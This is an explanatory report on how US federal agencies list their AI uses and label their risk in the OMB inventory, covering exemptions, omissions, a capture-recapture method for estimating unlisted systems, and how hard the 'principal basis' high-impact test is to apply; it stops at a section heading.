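# How US federal agencies classify the risk of their own AI, and what their record implies for self-classification of more capable systems

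## How the federal AI inventory works

The federal AI use case inventory is a public list, updated by agencies every year, of how the US government uses or plans to use artificial intelligence. Each entry covers one *AI use case*, a specific purpose for which an agency uses AI, such as reading medical scans or sorting tips sent to an FBI field office. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, writes the rules for the inventory, collects the entries and combines them into one file.

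Since 2024 agencies have also had to give each use a risk label. If an agency labels a use as risky, it must put safeguards in place, including testing, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. The agency that runs the system chooses the label, so it decides whether it must provide these safeguards. This is self-classification, and some rules for companies that build or deploy AI work the same way. The federal inventory is useful for evaluating such rules because it makes thousands of these decisions public, sometimes with the reasons for them.

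### Legal history

President Trump created the inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960. Nobody had a full picture of federal AI at the time. A census that year found 157 uses across 64 of 142 agencies, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), which follows entries through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. Congress then required the inventory by statute in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. An administration can therefore change the inventory's questions but cannot abolish it by executive order.

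The 2023 inventory had no risk labels. The Biden administration issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and followed it in March 2024 with OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. This memorandum introduced two labels for risky uses, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, and required safeguards for both.

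President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) recounts that his administration nonetheless kept much of the structure, including the inventories and the Chief AI Officers who oversee AI within each agency. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merged the two labels into one, "high-impact."

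### From an office's description to a public entry

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed an ultrasound scanner, the GE Logiq E10, in the 2025 inventory. Its path shows how the process works.

First, someone has to recognize that the scanner belongs on the list. The federal definition of AI covers simple statistical models that learn from data as well as generative AI, but not software that only follows rules written by people. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) instructs agencies to include a use when in doubt, though it exempts defense, intelligence and most basic research, and lets agencies report common office tools collectively. For each individual entry, the agency describes in its own words the problem the AI should solve, its expected benefits and its outputs.

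Next, the agency assigns each use one of four life-cycle stages. A *pre-deployment* use is still in development or acquisition. A *pilot* runs as a limited test. A *deployed* use actively supports the agency's work. A *retired* use appeared in the previous year's inventory, but the agency has since stopped developing or using it. The agency lists it once more and may then drop it. The 2024 form had five stages with different names, which Das and colleagues map to these four.

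Then comes the risk label. The options changed between the two years:

| Label | Inventory | Meaning | What the entry must add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rights-impacting, safety-impacting, or both | 2024 | The output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to critical services, or that affect safety, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets | Answers about safeguards |
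| Neither | 2024 | The agency judges that the use fits neither definition | Nothing |
| High-impact | 2025 | The output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to services, health, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets | Answers about safeguards, if the use is deployed |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | 2025 | The purpose is on OMB's list of presumptively risky purposes, but the agency decides that this use does not meet the definition | A written justification |
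| Not high-impact | 2025 | The agency judges that the use does not meet the definition | Nothing |

OMB lists 15 categories of purposes it presumes to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets federal benefits, and hiring. An official can still take such a use out of the high-impact category by documenting the reasons and notifying the Chief AI Officer, who may reverse the decision at any time. An agency that simply labels a use "not high-impact" does not have to explain why in the inventory.

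An entry's stage and impact label determine which other questions the agency must answer. VA marked the scanner as deployed and not high-impact. Das and colleagues note that because the scanner was deployed, VA had to report how it had acquired it and whether its use involved personally identifiable information. VA answered the first question ("Vendor Purchased") and left the second blank. Because VA had not labeled the scanner high-impact, it did not have to report whether it had completed an impact assessment. If it had used that label, it would have had to answer nine more questions, all about risk management.

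Those nine questions track what M-25-21 calls the minimum risk management practices. For a high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks;
2. complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights;
3. monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects once it is running;
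4. train the people who operate it to interpret its output and act on it;
5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. let end users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

The impact assessment needs an independent review, but the reviewer works in the same agency and need only have taken no part in developing the system. The official who accepts the risk then signs it. Since April 2026, an agency must stop using the AI if a high-impact use does not comply.

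Agencies can avoid the safeguards in two ways that do not involve the label. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the Chief AI Officer has certified it, and the agency lets people opt in or out when possible and applies the practices where practicable. A Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

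Agencies have to answer the inventory's questions about safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. By Das and colleagues' counts, only about half of the 2025 high-impact entries had reached that stage, so agencies did not have to answer the safeguard questions for the rest.

The agency submits its entries to OMB and posts a public version on its website. For the 2025 inventory, submissions were due December 22, 2025, and public versions were due January 28, 2026. The 43-day government shutdown had pushed these deadlines back from November and early December. OMB checks the submissions against its list of required fields, and it can ask a Chief AI Officer for the paperwork behind a decision to rebut a presumption. M-25-21 does not require OMB to approve the label.

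Finally, OMB compiles the posted lists into one file, the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, on the code-sharing site GitHub. This file can miss changes that agencies make to their lists after OMB last updates it. The Environmental Protection Agency posted its 2025 list on February 10, 2026 and revised it in April and May, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). The May revision came about three weeks after the last update to OMB's file reported in the press.

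As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for a 2026 inventory. That would be late by past standards. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* came out in August 2024, and guidance for 2025 was circulating inside the government by June.

### How many uses agencies report

The three consolidated files differ in how many entries and fields they contain. Das and colleagues counted both from OMB's files.

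| Inventory | Fields per entry | Entries | Uses flagged as risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 710 | No risk labels |
| 2024 | 62 | 2,133 | 351 rights- or safety-impacting |
| 2025 | 36 | 3,611 | 445 high-impact |

A further 110 entries in 2025 carried the label "presumed high-impact but determined not".

Published reports disagree about how fast the total grew. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% over 2024. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the trade publication FedScoop, gives nearly 70%, and Brookings gives 69%. They agree on the 2025 total but use different totals for 2024. GovExec used the total from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), which listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on December 17, 2024, the day after submissions were due. The departments of Justice, Education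 and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration had not yet reported. They had done so by January 23, 2025, and the updated page, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Those four agencies account for all 376 added entries, so the 69% figure is the right one.

Even the 69% increase overstates how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, rather than any major change in the agency's work.

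The early count also understates the share of risky uses. Martorana (2025), then the government's chief information officer, put that share at about 13% for 2024 in *AI in Action*. In the complete file it was 16.5%, because the Justice Department submitted 240 entries late and had flagged 124 of them. The share fell by a quarter to 12.3% in 2025, a change that almost disappears if the early figure is used. Part of the fall is dilution by NASA's entries, only one of which is high-impact. Without NASA in either year, the share falls from 16.6% to about 14%.

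The number of agencies in the 2025 file is less clear. GovExec counts 56 agencies that submitted something, while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The difference may be agencies that reported only common office tools or no AI at all, but neither source explains it.

### The limits of self-reported data

An inventory entry is an agency's statement about its own system. It is good evidence of which label the agency chose and which tests it claims to have run, but much weaker evidence that the label is right or the tests were sound. Das and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, which relies on agencies' public accounts rather than direct observation.

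Changes from one year to the next are especially easy to misread. In both 2024 and 2025, agencies were asked whether each use had an authority to operate, the security approval that a federal information system needs. For the Department of the Interior, 75.4% of the answers were yes in 2024, and 88.4% were no in 2025. Das and colleagues found 52 uses they could trace through both years whose answer changed from yes to no. It is unlikely that 52 systems lost their approval in a year. The department may have read the question differently the second time or changed its process, but the inventory doesn't show which.

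When a risk label looks wrong, the agency may have misclassified the system, or it may have had a good reason that it did not publish. When a label differs from last year's, only the form may have changed. Proving a misclassification requires evidence from outside the inventory or a description in the entry that plainly contradicts the label. Most of the odd cases in the record have neither and are better described as unexplained.

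Some answers are also missing or wrong. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, compared early inventories with the federal guidance and recommended that 15 agencies update theirs.

A single system is hard to follow over time. Agencies assign each use an identifier, which OMB forbids them to reuse after the use is retired, but in both years OMB let agencies remove identifiers from their public lists. The consolidated 2024 file has no identifier column, and 704 of the 2025 entries lack an identifier. Researchers have to match entries by name instead. Das and colleagues linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, first by exact title, then by scoring how similar the names and descriptions were and checking the likely pairs by hand. Brookings matched entries by agency and name and found a little over 1,000 matches.

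Entries do not always correspond one-to-one with systems. The Justice Department lists "Thomson Reuters CLEAR" twice, once for its firearms bureau and once for the US National Central Bureau, because both offices use the product. Das and colleagues therefore do not treat an entry without a match as a new or discontinued use. The agency may just have renamed it, split it in two or moved it to another office.

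## Systems that the inventory leaves out

A system may be missing from the public inventory because a rule exempts it, because the agency reported it to OMB but kept it off the public list, or because nobody at the agency reported it, perhaps not realizing that it was AI. The public file looks the same in all these cases, so a missing system does not prove that an agency broke the rules. Proving a violation would require evidence that the agency used the system during the period the inventory covers, that the system met the federal definition of AI, that no exemption applied, and that the system was not listed under another name. Few of the known cases meet all four conditions.

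An agency's duty to provide safeguards does not depend on whether a system is listed in the inventory. If the system is not listed, however, outsiders cannot see which risk label the agency chose, or whether it considered the system's risk at all.

### What agencies may lawfully leave out

OMB's 2025 guidance keeps six kinds of AI use partly or wholly off the public list.

| Kind of use | What OMB receives | What the public sees | Limits |
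| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department | No entries, only waivers of safeguards | Summaries of those waivers | None; the whole department is exempt |
| Intelligence community | No entries | Nothing | Applies to AI in use within the community |
| National security systems | No entries | Nothing | Applies to AI that is a component of such a system |
| Basic and applied research | No entries | Nothing | Agencies must list research with certain links to their operations or decisions |
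| Uses unsuitable for release | A full entry | Nothing, or part of the entry | The agency needs a legal ground |
| Common commercial tools | One line per task for the whole agency | The same line | High-impact uses need their own entry |

GAO reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies but could examine the inventories of only 11, because the Defense Department is exempt from certain reporting requirements.

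The intelligence exemption also affects agencies that do publish inventories. Parts of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration belong to the intelligence community, so the same product could need an inventory entry when one FBI office uses it but not when another does. The Justice Department's inspector general has reviewed how both agencies are adopting AI in their intelligence roles (DOJ OIG, 2024). National security systems, which serve purposes such as intelligence, military command and classified communications, raise a similar problem because some of them belong to civilian agencies.

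Agencies have had the most trouble deciding when they can omit AI used in research. An agency may omit AI that it uses to carry out basic or applied research, but it must still list the AI if the research aims to develop a particular application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operations.

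NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it listed research projects, which shows how much can depend on this rule. According to FedScoop, NASA cited "changes in reporting requirements" and feedback on its 2024 submission, but did not say which requirement had changed. It may have been the condition about developing applications for the agency, which the summary of exclusions in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) does not mention. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the government-wide increase from 69% to 51%.

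The Energy Department's count has swung for similar reasons. It rose in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counts as research and development, fell the next year, and more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025. Without NASA and Energy, the government-wide increase is about 40%, although some of Energy's latest rise may be real growth.

The definition of AI can also affect the totals. Agencies had to list every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much AI an agency uses, and an even worse one for comparing agencies that interpret the research rule differently.

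Agencies can also report an AI use to OMB but withhold it from the public. They need a legal ground, such as an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. OMB says agencies may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or violations of law. But the agency itself decides whether a ground applies, and OMB's guidance does not require it to publish how many uses it has withheld.

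The IRS figures give an idea of how much a public inventory can leave out. GAO found that in December 2024 the IRS had 107 AI uses in its internal inventory and 49 in its public one. In June 2025 it had 126 active uses, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The IRS may not be typical, since it uses much of its AI to detect fraud and tax evasion, and publishing details could help people avoid detection.

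Law enforcement agencies used to have more freedom to omit AI systems from their inventories. *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a recommendation on the government's AI.gov site, objected that the rules at the time had a vague exclusion for "sensitive law enforcement" interests. GAO had found that the Justice Department met every inventory requirement, although the department had omitted significant programs. When asked, GAO explained that Justice had deemed those programs sensitive, a decision that nobody outside the department had to approve. An auditor who checks only for compliance can therefore pass an inventory with large gaps.

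The 2025 guidance no longer exempts law enforcement as such from reporting to OMB, but agencies can still keep sensitive uses off the public list. The Department of Justice withheld information for both 2024 and 2025. According to its *AI Inventory* page, for 2024 it applied the FOIA standard and preferred releasing part of an entry to withholding all of it. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that for 2025 the department again noted that it had withheld some information because of legal and policy restrictions. The FBI's entries still rose from 19 to 50.

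### Common commercial tools

The exemption for common commercial tools covers the most widespread AI in government. OMB lists 20 everyday tasks, including transcribing meetings, summarizing long reports, drafting documents and writing code. An agency states once for each task whether it uses AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's form, *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), also has columns for the product's name and a rough number of users, such as "1-100". Some small agencies report only these tools. The US International Trade Commission found no other AI that it had to list, and its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) consists of commercial tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

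Das and colleagues counted 37 agencies that named Microsoft Copilot, out of the 45 in the commercial file. The file does not describe individual uses of Copilot, such as which office uses it, on what data, for which decisions or under whose oversight. The file is also hard to compare with earlier years. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Some of the increase is probably real growth, but agencies had to enter each use separately in 2024 and could answer yes once for the whole agency in 2025.

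The same task on OMB's list may be trivial or serious, depending on the document. An employee can ask Copilot to summarize a conference report or the medical file of someone applying for benefits, and both fit the description "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report". If the summary of the medical file served as a principal basis for the benefits decision, the use would be high-impact and need its own entry, but the agency would first have to know about it. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* pointed out in 2025 that agencies tend to give chatbots directly to staff, who may then find their own uses. By 2026, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official said at an event that FedScoop covered.

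In its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), OMB also asked agencies for figures on the AI uses they did not have to list individually. Its 2025 guidance replaced this request with the commercial list, so there is no longer even a total for exempt research.

The inventory can also miss short-lived uses, although OMB does not describe them as exempt. This is because the "retired" stage covers only uses from the previous year's inventory. If an agency adopted a tool in February 2025 and dropped it in September, the tool would have come too late for the 2024 inventory and would have fitted none of the four life-cycle stages by the time of the 2025 submissions. Read literally, the guidance never required the agency to list it.

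### Documented failures to report

In the early years, many agencies published no inventory. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for inventories in October and November 2022, more than half a year after the deadline. They identified 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the 2020 executive order might cover. They found neither a separate inventory nor entries in the parent agency's list for 168 of them (76%).

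That figure could exaggerate the problem, because an agency without AI did not have to say so. Lawrence and colleagues therefore repeated the count for narrower groups. Of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 78 had published nothing (62%), as had 23 of the 49 agencies where an earlier census had found AI in use (47%). The last figure is the strongest evidence of a problem, because those agencies probably did have AI to report. An agency that uses no AI must now tell OMB and post a notice on its website.

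Even agencies that published inventories left out systems they had described publicly elsewhere. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses its Traveler Verification Service to match travelers' faces against photographs. The agency had built a public website about the technology and published six privacy assessments, but the DHS inventory omitted the system. An agency can evidently document a system well for one legal purpose and still leave it off a list kept for another.

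In 2023, reporters found more such cases. FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem* reported that the Transportation Security Administration had listed only a tool for assessing COVID-19 risk and left out its facial recognition program. The Small Business Administration reported no AI in May 2023, the same month it announced AI for vetting loan applications. A spokesperson said the first phase of the agency's search had looked only at internal efficiency. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had omitted several projects because they were still in development, although agencies were supposed to list planned uses.

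Even the government's central list of inventories was incomplete. Fu (2023), a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, found 182 uses in inventories from four agencies that the list on AI.gov had missed. NASA and the Energy Department accounted for 177 of them.

The best-documented recent failure is at the IRS, where GAO compared the internal inventory with contracts and interviews. The inventory omitted AI used by ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me used AI. The inventory also omitted several tools that help the Criminal Investigation unit gather online information to build criminal cases. The officials responsible for these tools knew that the IRS had an oversight process for AI, but not that it applied to tools from contractors. They also worried that listing the tools would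 reveal sensitive information to people outside law enforcement.

These were clear omissions, because IRS policy required all AI to be in the internal inventory, whether or not it was made public. GAO examined the list as it stood in June 2025. By the time of its report, the IRS had started adding two ID.me uses, and Criminal Investigation planned to submit seven more, so the omissions do not show that the tools are missing from the published 2025 inventory.

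Other systems may still be missing from the inventory. About 80% of the IRS's listed uses involved contractors to some degree, but as of May 2025 its procurement office had not searched its existing contracts for AI. Such a search is difficult because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that will produce it.

Other gaps are temporary, because some uses are listed late. Of the uses in the IRS inventory, 43 began before August 2022 but did not appear until 2023 or later. The IRS started work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems. No rule made the tool secret, but it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

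### Missing entries that nobody has explained

In the 2023 inventory, for example, the FBI listed a project called "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr" as being in its "initiation" phase. Rekognition analyzes images and video and can recognize faces, but the entry did not mention facial recognition. FedScoop reported that neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would clarify whether the project involved it. The question mattered because Amazon had announced a moratorium on police use of Rekognition.

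The FBI's Rekognition entry was gone from the 2024 inventory, as FedScoop noted. The FBI may have abandoned the project, withheld the entry as sensitive or moved the work to an office that falls under the intelligence exemption. Abandonment alone would not fully explain the gap, because OMB's draft rules for 2024 told agencies not to remove retired uses, according to FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*. (The State Department had just removed nine entries without explanation, though several looked like duplicates.) The Department of Justice says in its notes on the 2024 inventory that it withheld some sensitive information, but does not mention Rekognition.

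Rekognition reappeared in the 2025 inventory under a different Justice Department agency. The US Marshals Service was considering using it to find duplicate records of prisoners, and labeled the use high-impact and pre-deployment, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Because the department listed Rekognition again, a blanket policy of hiding it is unlikely. It is still unknown why the FBI's entry disappeared.

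AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump created in January 2025, is even harder to check. The evidence comes mainly from litigation and records requests. Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, obtained May and June 2025 emails from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that describe a spreadsheet containing a "system's thorough analysis" of HUD regulations, with passages marked for elimination. Democracy Forward suggests the system may be SweetREX or the DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool, both of which the press had already reported on.

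In October 2025 the group sued HUD, OMB (which collects the inventories) and two other agencies, alleging that they had not responded to requests for records on AI in rulemaking, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* (2025).

The emails are good evidence that HUD used some automated system to review its regulations, but they do not identify the system. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that the 2025 inventory omitted a particular DOGE tool that it should have included. HUD may never have had to list its system if the agency used it only during the spring and summer. The inventory did include some politically sensitive tools. FedScoop found that the Department of Health and Human Services reported two that look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs.

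### Estimating how many systems are missing

Individual cases show that agencies omit systems, but not how many. To estimate the number, researchers need a second list of the same kind of systems, preferably one compiled for a different purpose.

In *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*, Lurie, Fauser and colleagues (2026) compared the inventory with two other kinds of federal record. One is the system-of-records notice, which the Privacy Act requires when an agency keeps files on people and retrieves them by name or identifying number. The other is the information collection request, which an agency must send to OMB before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions. Both requirements apply whether or not the agency considers a system to be AI or high-impact AI, so the records are a useful check on self-reporting.

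According to Das and colleagues, the study found that systems are hard to follow from one kind of record to another. The records have no persistent identifiers and differ in how much a single record covers, and the inventory appears only once a year. For example, a privacy notice might cover a whole database, while the inventory has separate entries for several tools that use it.

Other countries' records have similar problems. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) covers 8,368 records from registers in 72 countries. Where several sources covered the same place, they overlapped only in part. Each source may miss many systems, or the sources may just have different rules about what to include.

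If the matching is good enough, capture-recapture can use the overlap to estimate the total. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

For AI systems, let n1 be the number in the inventory, n2 the number in an independent source and m the number in both. The estimated total N is

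N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose an agency has 200 systems in its inventory, and an independent source lists 60 of the agency's systems, 40 of which are also in the inventory. The inventory contains two thirds of the systems in the independent source. If it also contains two thirds of all the agency's systems, the total is 200 × 60 / 40 = 300, and about 100 are missing from the inventory. The independent source lists 20 of these. The other 80 are on neither list, and their number is an estimate based on the overlap between the two.

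Because the numbers are so small, the estimated total is uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from about 250 to 345 systems, so the inventory could be missing about 50 to 145 of them.

The formula also assumes that being on one list does not make a system more likely to be on the other, which is doubtful for federal AI. A large facial recognition program at airports attracts privacy notices, news stories and lawsuits, and the staff who compile the inventory are likely to know about it. Both lists may miss a small scoring tool inside a contractor's software. If both lists are more likely to include visible systems, the overlap m is too large and the estimate of N is too low.

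The error can be surprisingly large. In the table below, the two lists have the same totals as before, but the agency actually has 600 systems.

| | Visible systems | Obscure systems | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems the agency really has | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| In the inventory | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| In the independent source | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| In both | 39 | 1 | 40 |

A researcher who saw only the totals for the two lists and their overlap would again estimate 300 systems in total, which implies that the inventory is missing 100. It is actually missing 400. The independent source consists mostly of visible systems, and the inventory covers 75% of those. The inventory covers only one in eight of the obscure systems, but the source contains too few of them to affect the overlap much. A system that someone deliberately keeps off both lists does not affect the estimate at all.

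Other errors push the estimate up. If a researcher fails to match 10 of the 40 shared systems because their names differ, m falls to 30 and N rises to 400, which adds 100 systems that do not exist. Lawful exclusions can also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the 60 systems in the independent source are exempt research projects and none of them is in the inventory, removing them lowers the estimate to 200 × 50 / 40 = 250 and halves the apparent gap.

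The visibility problem can be partly fixed, because only one of the two lists needs to be a random sample. If the 60 systems had been drawn at random from all 600, about 20 of them would have been in the inventory, and the formula would have given the right answer. An auditor could get closer to this by drawing an agency's contracts at random and asking each vendor whether its product contains AI. That would still miss software the agency wrote itself and employees' own uses of a general chatbot.

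## The test that decides whether a system is high-impact

Once an agency has listed a use, it must decide whether that use is high-impact. In M-25-21, OMB makes the answer depend on two things. The AI's output must serve as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

1. a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
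2. access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
3. access to essential government services or support;
4. people's health and physical safety;
5. the safety of the public or of critical infrastructure;
6. strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information.

Often a decision clearly has such an effect, as when someone loses a disability benefit. Judging how far the decision rests on the software is much harder, and OMB does not define "principal basis". OMB's wording does allow a decision to have more than one, since the test is whether the output is *a* principal basis rather than *the* principal basis.

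OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact area without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The classification of most tools that advise a person is therefore open to argument.

### The presumption and how agencies rebut it

The 15 categories of purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact fall into five broad areas.

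| Area | Purposes presumed high-impact |
| --- | --- |
| Physical safety and security | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services; movements of robots and vehicles that could injure people; use of force; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of structures or equipment that would be dangerous if they failed; access to government facilities |
| Health | Medical functions of devices, diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, allocation of care under public insurance, control of health insurance costs |
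| Policing and immigration | Risk assessments of individuals, identification of suspects, crime forecasts, biometric identification, and decisions on sentencing, parole and bail; risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or stay; biometric identification of people in public places |
| Benefits and federal jobs | Applications, eligibility, fraud detection and penalties in critical federal services; hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal |
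| Speech, trade and language | Limits on protected speech; sanctions and export controls; translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency decision |

Whether a use is high-impact depends on the definition, so a use can qualify without being on the list, and a listed use may turn out not to qualify.

OMB settled on this mix of a definition and a list in 2024. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's response to comments on the draft of M-24-10, describes how some commenters wanted an exhaustive list of consequential decisions and others wanted tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected an exhaustive list because agencies do too many different things for anyone to list every risky use, and because a use's risk depends heavily on context. It considered its own approach more streamlined than tiers.

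The 2025 list has a drafting problem. OMB presumes a use to be high-impact if it falls into one of the listed categories and the AI serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action. An agency therefore has to decide whether the AI is a principal basis, which is the hardest part of the test, before it knows whether the presumption applies. Read literally, the list adds little beyond confirming that decisions in these areas matter.

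This affects whether the public learns why an agency decided a system was not high-impact. Suppose two agencies use the same fraud-detection model, and both believe it is not a principal basis for any decision. One concludes that the presumption never applied, labels the model "not high-impact" and publishes no reason. The other thinks the model's purpose alone triggers the presumption, so it labels the model "presumed high-impact but determined not" and has to publish a justification.

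To rebut the presumption, an "appropriate agency official" puts the reasons in writing and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who can overturn the decision but does not have to approve it. The agency must then publish a summary of the decision and its justification, as far as law and policy allow. OMB does not specify which official is appropriate, but elsewhere in the memorandum it tells agencies to let officials at the lowest appropriate level assess and accept the risks of AI. It also encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI use achieves, so the official who rebuts the presumption may be someone who wants the tool.

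### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Published accounts differ on how new this test is. FedScoop reported that OMB had merged the two old labels and "changed the criteria". Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that the framework still centers on AI that serves as a principal basis for consequential decisions. Some of the confusion comes from comparing M-24-10's phrase "control or significantly influence" with the 2025 phrase "principal basis", which makes it look as if OMB made the test much narrower.

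OMB already used "principal basis" in the 2024 definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and told agencies to consider it when they assessed a use. The phrase "control or significantly influence" comes from an appendix, where it determined which uses fell under the presumption. OMB later kept the definition much the same but narrowed the presumption and made it easier to rebut.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
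| --- | --- | --- |
| Core of the definition | Output is a principal basis for a decision; for safety, also output that itself produces an action | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action |
| Role of AI that triggers the presumption | It controls or significantly influences the outcome of a listed activity or decision | It serves as a principal basis for a decision or action in a listed category |
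| Who can rebut | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the task | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| Evidence needed | A documented risk assessment of that system in its context | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days, with supporting evidence | On request |
| Later checks | Reassessment after significant changes; yearly certification | The Chief AI Officer may revisit the decision at any time |

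The table of deadlines at the end of M-25-21 includes reporting these determinations directly to OMB, but the paragraph the table cites covers only waivers.

The definition also changed in smaller ways. In 2024, a decision could be rights-impacting only if it concerned a specific person or organization. OMB broadened the definition in 2025 by dropping that condition. But it also narrowed the definition by removing climate and environmental harm, along with language that covered decisions with only the *potential* to affect safety significantly.

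The list of purposes also became shorter. The 2024 lists included detecting emotions, monitoring students online, screening tenants, recommending child custody and maintaining the integrity of elections. None of these has a separate entry on the 2025 list. An agency can still find that such a use meets the definition, but if it decides otherwise, it does not have to publish a reason.

### A tool that ranks cases for people to review

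The test is hardest to apply to software that selects which cases people look at. For example, an agency might pay a benefit to 10,000 people but have enough staff to check only 500 files a year for overpayments. A model scores every file, and employees read the 500 with the highest scores. The employees, not the model, decide whether the agency has paid too much and, if so, cut the payment.

An official could reasonably label this model not high-impact, because the employee bases the decision that matters, the cut, on the evidence in the file. The score is not among the employee's reasons, and the employee would have reached the same conclusion about that file without it.

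Another official could just as reasonably label it high-impact. The agency also decides whose file to check, based only on the score. If a check stops payments for a month or requires the person to produce old documents, the decision to check has a material effect whatever the employee finds. OMB's list includes both eligibility for benefits and fraud detection.

A model can matter a great deal even when every human decision is sound. Suppose half of the 10,000 people live in the north and half in the south, and the agency has overpaid 250 people in each region. The model tends to give northerners higher scores, so the staff check 400 northern files and 100 southern ones. They find overpayments in a fifth of the files from each region, 80 in the north and 20 in the south. Every cut is correct, but 32% of the overpaid northerners lose money, compared with 8% of the overpaid southerners, entirely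 because of the model.

The two officials disagree because "basis" can mean what justifies a decision or what brings it about. The contents of the file justify each cut, but the score determines which files anyone reads. OMB does not specify which meaning it intends. In a separate section on risk, it warns that AI can cause harm even when nobody notices a decision, such as when software "silently declines to take an action". That could happen to applicants if a model picked some for fast approval and left the others waiting.

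Das and colleagues describe tools of both kinds at the Social Security Administration. The agency's Quick Disability Determinations model finds claims that are very likely to be approved and that have readily available medical evidence, so that staff can decide them quickly. Two other models flag claims with a high likelihood of error for closer review.

In the 2025 inventory, agencies labeled almost half of such triage tools high-impact. With the rest, a human still makes each final decision, but Das and colleagues point out that the tools shape outcomes before anyone reviews the case. One would expect a near-even split if agencies differ over which decision to consider, although some of the tools may also have more serious effects than others.

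### The case against "principal basis" and the case for it

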